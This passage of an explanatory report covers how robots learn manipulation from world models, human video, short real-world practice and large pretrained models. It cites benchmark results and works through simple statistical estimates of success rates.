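(1.1^t − 1) / 0.1 mm

This is 16 mm after ten steps, which may be enough to miss the stem, and about 1.2 metres after 50.

Assran and colleagues found that their model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, which is why the arm needed pictures of intermediate stages. Replanning after every movement helps, since each new picture removes the accumulated error. But it can't help much if the right first movement depends on something that will happen 50 steps later.

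Limited memory also makes long predictions less reliable. Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A person who tried 16 tasks inside the model, including building, completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. The earlier model tended to generate large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

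### Contact and soft objects

Touch is hard to simulate because a tiny difference can completely change the result. A finger 1 mm too far from an apple exerts no force on it, and a finger 1 mm too close may push it away. The tests with real arms show the same difficulty in learned models. V-JEPA 2 always reached the right place but grasped the box in only a quarter of attempts. A planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video, reached the right place 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task.

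Soft objects are also hard to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a towel can fold anywhere. Describing it as a 50 × 50 grid of points in space takes 7,500 numbers, and its movement depends on how the cloth stretches and rubs against itself. *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero and colleagues, 2024) compared four popular simulators with recordings of a real cloth and found a gap between simulation and reality in each.

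Learned models may eventually do better here, because they can learn from video of real towels instead of from equations. Hafner and colleagues trained their model on robot recordings, and people could use it to make an imagined arm move a towel and turn over a bowl. This is promising, but the researchers didn't train a policy in that model and test it on a real arm.

### Trading trials for computation

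Learning with world models takes fewer real trials but more computation. Hafner and colleagues used 256 to 1,024 specialised chips to train their models. The arm that planned with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, so picking up a cup and putting it down took almost five minutes. With Cosmos, choosing each movement took four minutes, and the whole task took more than an hour.

The same trade-off exists without a world model. Feigenbaum and colleagues' five-part agent scored 14% higher than the original but used about eight times as much computing time. More computing time doesn't always help, since a single network of about the same total size used 14 times as much as the original and scored lower, at 0.72.

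For a physical robot, the trade can still save time and money. Dreamer 4's model generates video slightly faster than real time on one chip. If a model of the sorting arm ran at that speed on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, a million 10-second attempts would cost about $5,600, and 1,000 chips could finish them in under three hours. On one real arm, the same attempts would take 231 days and cost about $160,000 in supervision and repairs. The model would also need training first, which could cost far more than running it.

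Language-model developers have less reason to replace real trials with predicted ones, because a model that writes code can run it. Running the code usually takes less compute than predicting the result and is always more accurate.

### Whether imagined trials count

EfficientZero V2 took 100,000 real actions in each Atari game, but it simulated 16 continuations before each action. That makes 1.6 million simulated continuations per game, not counting those it ran when it revisited earlier play.

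Byrnes argues that a comparison with people should count such imagined experience. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, he says, its 40 million games of self-play would still be an important fact about how it learns. He adds that imagining takes up people's attention. Someone replaying yesterday's conversation takes in little of what is in front of them, so imagined experience partly replaces real experience.

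Whether imagined attempts should be counted depends on the purpose of the count. A packing house manager cares about bruised apples and lost time, and imagined attempts cause neither. Byrnes agrees that these methods are useful when computation is plentiful and data is scarce. His objection concerns whether machines have become as good at learning as people are.

Counting trials can't easily settle that question, because nobody knows how many attempts a person imagines. If the brain runs many fast, unconscious simulations, people also use far more trials than anyone can observe, and EfficientZero V2 may learn more like a person than it seems to. Byrnes doubts this. Researchers can still report real and imagined trials separately, since a method can use far fewer real trials but more imagined ones.

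## Teaching robots from human video and short real-world practice

Simulators and learned world models still predict contact poorly, so a robot that handles objects needs some data from the real world. Two sources that take little effort are video of people doing the task by hand and a few hours of practice on the real robot while a person corrects its mistakes. Either can quickly teach a robot to do a single task in conditions much like those it trained in. Working reliably in unfamiliar homes and factories is much harder, and there is still little evidence that robots can do it.

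### What a video leaves out

A policy for a robot arm has to output movements, but a video of someone picking up an apple doesn't show the commands that would make a robot's motors do the same. It also doesn't show how hard the fingers press, so a firm grip can look just like one that is about to slip. Children learn a lot by watching people with bodies like theirs, but many robot arms have only a two-jawed gripper instead of five fingers and a flexible wrist.

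In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a similar list of what a robot has to deal with when picking up a coffee mug: the geometry of the scene, the motion of its hand and the contact with the mug.

The missing motor commands are the easiest of these problems to solve. Standard software can calculate how a robot's joints must move to put its gripper in a given place. The policy then only has to predict where the gripper should go and when it should close. A video can provide examples of both if a program can track the person's hand in three dimensions.

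### Thirty minutes of video

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, taught robot arms this way without any robot data. A person wore glasses with built-in cameras and repeated each task for up to 30 minutes. Software then processed the video in four steps:

1. It treated the thumb and index finger as the two jaws of a gripper. The midpoint between the fingertips gave the gripper's position, and the distance between them showed whether it was open.
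2. It tracked the position and orientation of each object.
3. It erased the person's arm from the pictures and drew a virtual gripper in its place.
4. It calculated where each hand was relative to each object.

The last step gives the person and the robot a shared description of the task. If T_hand and T_object are matrices that record each one's position and orientation, the hand's position relative to the object is

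T_object⁻¹ × T_hand

Moving the camera changes both matrices but not this product, so "five centimetres above the apple, pointing down" means the same thing for a hand in a kitchen and a gripper in a laboratory.

The researchers tested four tasks: putting a croissant on a plate, unstacking cups, watering flowers and turning a crank. With 30 minutes of video per task, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of runs on average, over 40 runs of each task. With 15 minutes, it succeeded in 75%. ACT, an established imitation method, reached 51% after 30 minutes of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely.

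The researchers measured how success depends on the amount of video only for the croissant task.

| Training data | Success on the croissant task |
|---|---|
| About 7 minutes of human video | 50% |
| 30 minutes of human video | 95% |
| 30 minutes of teleoperation, same kind of policy | 65% |
| 30 minutes of teleoperation, ACT | 52.5% |

With 40 runs, an observed success rate of 95% is consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 99%, and an observed rate of 65% is consistent with a true rate of about 50% to 78%. The advantage of human video on this task is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Part of the advantage comes from speed, because half an hour was enough for roughly 45 demonstrations by hand, at about 40 seconds each, or 30 by teleoperation, at about 60 seconds each. The demonstrations by hand were also smoother and more varied.

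The shared description contributed most of the success. On the flower task, a policy trained on unedited video succeeded in 7.5% of runs. Editing the video to show the robot instead of a person raised this to 32.5%, while adding the relative positions to the unedited video raised it to 85%.

The thirty minutes counts only the additional data, because the programs that find hands and objects had already been trained on far more. The method assumes that an object doesn't slip once the gripper holds it, and its precision stops improving at about a centimetre.

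*HumanEgo* is mainly evidence of fast learning on narrow tasks. The policies coped with some changes, averaging 85% to 91% on two of the tasks when Wang and colleagues changed the lighting, background, camera angle or objects. But the researchers changed only one of these at a time, and a real kitchen can differ in all of them at once.

### Adding a few robot demonstrations

A more complicated robot is harder to teach from human video alone. *DexRoam* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a robot with a wheeled base, a movable torso and head, two arms, and two hands with 12 joints each. People recorded demonstrations while wearing a virtual-reality headset and a camera.

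Software converted each recording in three stages. It first mapped the person's body onto the robot's. It then described each movement as a change from the current position rather than as a target position, so that the person's height and arm length mattered less. Finally, it slowed the recording to match the robot's pace. When the researchers skipped the second stage, the robot failed every run of the two tasks they tested. Skipping the third stage reduced average success on those tasks from 68% to 44%.

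The main experiment covered five tasks, with 20 runs per task for each training method. With the best method, adding human demonstrations to the robot's own raised average success from 29% to 56% for one pretrained model and from 32% to 57% for another.

The researchers tested how many robot demonstrations this could save on three of the tasks. With 25 robot demonstrations and 50 human ones, the first model did at least as well as with 50 robot demonstrations alone. The second model came within five percentage points, or one run in 20, of its robot-only result. Neither model ever completed a task without robot demonstrations, but ten were enough to improve results sharply.

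The contrast with *HumanEgo* probably arises because *DexRoam*'s policy has more to learn. It has to coordinate a whole body from camera images, and human video can't show how the robot's own body looks and responds. *HumanEgo*'s policy receives the positions of hands and objects and controls only grippers.

Human demonstrations made the robot more adaptable, but not reliable. When Zhou and colleagues moved one task, picking up a can of crisps, to a new scene, the success rate fell from 90% to 55% for the robot trained with human data and from 50% to 20% for the one trained without it. The hands also couldn't sense force or touch, so they sometimes made contact with an object without gripping it firmly enough.

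Two robots working together are harder to steer remotely than one, which makes human demonstrations more attractive. In *DUET*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of people doing four shared tasks, such as tilting a board to slide fruit into a basket. A recording took an average of 42 seconds to collect, compared with 228 seconds for a demonstration made by teleoperating both robots.

A policy trained on 60 human demonstrations and then 30 robot demonstrations beat a policy trained on 50 robot demonstrations on all four tasks, in 30 runs each. The robot-only policy succeeded in 33% to 50% of runs. Across the four tasks, however, the combined data would take about 625 minutes to collect, only 18% less than the roughly 761 minutes for the robot-only data. The 30 robot demonstrations account for almost three-quarters of the 625 minutes.

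### An hour or two of practice

Demonstrations show a robot what to do, but they include few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which practice provides. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a method that makes reinforcement learning on a real robot fast enough to finish in an afternoon.

A person first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, which are used to train a network to recognise when the task is done. This network provides the reward. The person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the person takes over with a hand-held controller whenever it gets stuck. These corrections are frequent at first and become rarer as the robot improves. The program stores the demonstrations, corrections and practice attempts, and trains on them repeatedly.

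The corrections mostly remove the problem of finding the first success. On the 20-press lock, the equivalent would be someone pressing the right button whenever the arm hesitated.

The researchers trained 12 separate policies for jobs such as inserting a memory card and fitting a belt onto pulleys. Eleven took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the belt policy took 6. All 12 reached 100% success, while policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7%. On the belt task, success rose from 2% to 100%. The average time per task fell from 9.6 seconds to 5.4.

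If each attempt and reset took 20 seconds, an hour and a half of practice would include only 270 attempts, far fewer than the 580,000 recorded grasps used to train *QT-Opt*. But *QT-Opt* learned to pick up objects it had never seen, while a HIL-SERL policy learns one short job at one workstation. In the memory card task, the robot usually started with the card already in its gripper.

Other laboratories have since reduced the human effort and found harder cases. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person's corrections with automatic ones and starts from a single demonstration. Its method needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, though the researchers kept the scene the same in every attempt.

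*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested HIL-SERL and a modified version of it on five tasks. On the hardest, an assembly task, HIL-SERL succeeded 10% of the time after 140 minutes of training, while the modified version succeeded 62.5% of the time after 122 minutes. The perfect scores from 2024 therefore don't mean that every narrow task can be learned in an hour or two.

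### Practice on longer jobs

Making an espresso or assembling a box takes far more steps than inserting a card. For such tasks, the start-up Physical Intelligence begins with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it through practice.

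After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A critic, as in PPO, learns from these labels to predict how much longer the robot will need from any point. The training program can then estimate whether an action helped:

advantage = reward during the action + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Suppose the robot loses one point per second, so its value is minus the number of seconds it predicts it still needs. It predicts 30 seconds, spends three seconds picking up a cup, and then predicts 24. The advantage is −3 − 24 + 30 = 3, because the robot is now on track to finish three seconds earlier than it first predicted.

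The program labels each action as having a positive or negative advantage, and the model learns to produce both kinds. In use, the model receives the "positive" label, so it produces the better actions. This lets it learn from failed attempts too. The method can also reuse old recordings, which the policy gradient does badly.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso-making and folding varied laundry. Success reached about 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The table gives details for two tasks and a later experiment on a large group of robots. The hours for those two tasks are upper limits calculated from the time allowed per attempt.

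| Task | Practice | Human corrections during practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts, at most 33 robot-hours | None | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 1,920 attempts, at most 320 robot-hours | In 720 attempts | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Packing a phone | 9,834 attempts, 660 robot-hours | None | Success up from 79.2% to 98.3% |

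In all three cases, people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced another method that speeds up precise tasks with a "few hours of data".

### Ninety-six robots learning together

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), ninety-six robots of the same type shared one policy as they practised placing a phone and its accessories in a box. The run took less than eight hours, including an hour for the operators' lunch.

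The robots learned by copying their own successful attempts, and the program used failures only to choose which parts to copy most. If a robot dropped a charger, the program took about three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the robots more often on what they had done in those moments. In a smaller test with 16 robots, removing this search reduced the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

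Average success across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, over 120 runs per task on two robots not used in training. The policies beat people who steered the robots remotely. Those people succeeded at phone packing only 75% of the time, so a policy that copied them perfectly would have done much worse than these policies.

With only eight robots, practice lowered success on phone packing and stool assembly, perhaps because the successful attempts covered too few of the situations that caused failures. The starting policies had also needed human demonstrations and corrections, which raised average success from 36% to 81% before this practice began.

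With two failures in 120 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. Even at the measured rate, a factory packing 1,000 phones a day would have to fix about 17 boxes daily. The results are strong evidence that practice can make a robot good at a narrow task, but the researchers tested only one type of robot and used a separate policy for each task.

### Robot models with 100,000 hours of data

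Developers hope that pretraining one large model on many jobs will let them avoid training a robot separately for each one. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 20,000 hours of real-world data from nine kinds of robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours, more than ten times the one-year dataset in Goldberg's estimate of the robot data gap. People recorded the Xiaomi data with hand-held grippers, so they didn't need a robot for every hour of it.

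More data seems to help. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, success kept rising as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), the average share of a task that the robot completed rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of data to 0.67 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The model's prediction error also fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the data (a log-linear scaling law).

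If task completion followed such a law too, it would have risen by about 0.074 with each doubling. Reaching 0.95 would take around 69,000 hours. This is a rough extrapolation, since the trend can't continue past 1 and the last few percentage points may take the most hours.

Human video can supply some of these hours, but it helped *UniWAM* only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours. With less data, the differences between people and robots seem to have outweighed the extra information. *HumanEgo* could use a few minutes of video because its designers had already built in a description shared by people and robots, whereas a large model has to learn one.

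*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that the success rate itself followed a log-linear law when models trained on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video and then on robot data. In its tests, mostly in simulation, one model did worse in unfamiliar settings, succeeding 92% of the time in tidy scenes like those it had trained on but 69% when the scenes varied at random. A second model, pretrained on human and robot data together, reached 85% in the varied scenes.

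### Homes and workplaces the robot hasn't seen

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model could clean up a real kitchen or bedroom it had never been in, although the company called the model "far from perfect". A year later, the company announced a general model, *π0.7* (2026), that matched its specialised models on a range of tasks and showed "the first signs of compositional generalization", the ability to combine known skills to do something new.

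*π0.7* (2026) reports that the model followed instructions involving kitchen appliances in places it hadn't seen. The model also folded laundry on a type of robot that had no laundry-folding examples in the training data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence credits the way it trained the model more than the network's design. The training prompts were much more detailed than a short task description and included how to do the task.

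These results are the best evidence here of learning that carries over to open settings, because the robot did things nobody had trained it to do in that place or with that body. But a robot that can do a new task may not do it reliably. An unfamiliar kitchen can have thousands of small variations, and a robot that breaks one glass in a hundred is not ready to work there alone.

The longest runs so far involved narrower jobs. Amin and colleagues had one robot make espresso for 13 hours, and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. If each item took three minutes, the second robot would have folded 40 items in two hours. By the rule of three, 40 items without an interruption show only, with 95% confidence, that interruptions affect fewer than about 7.5% of items, and results from one home are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in another.

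Some robots are already doing such jobs for customers. A partner of Physical Intelligence uses its models to fold clothes in laundromats and homes. The garments vary widely in size, shape and fabric, so folding them is much less uniform than inserting a memory card, but the robot still has only one job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other companies in a test version that lets customers upload their own data and train the model further. Customers would have little use for further training if the general model already worked well enough on every robot and in every workplace.
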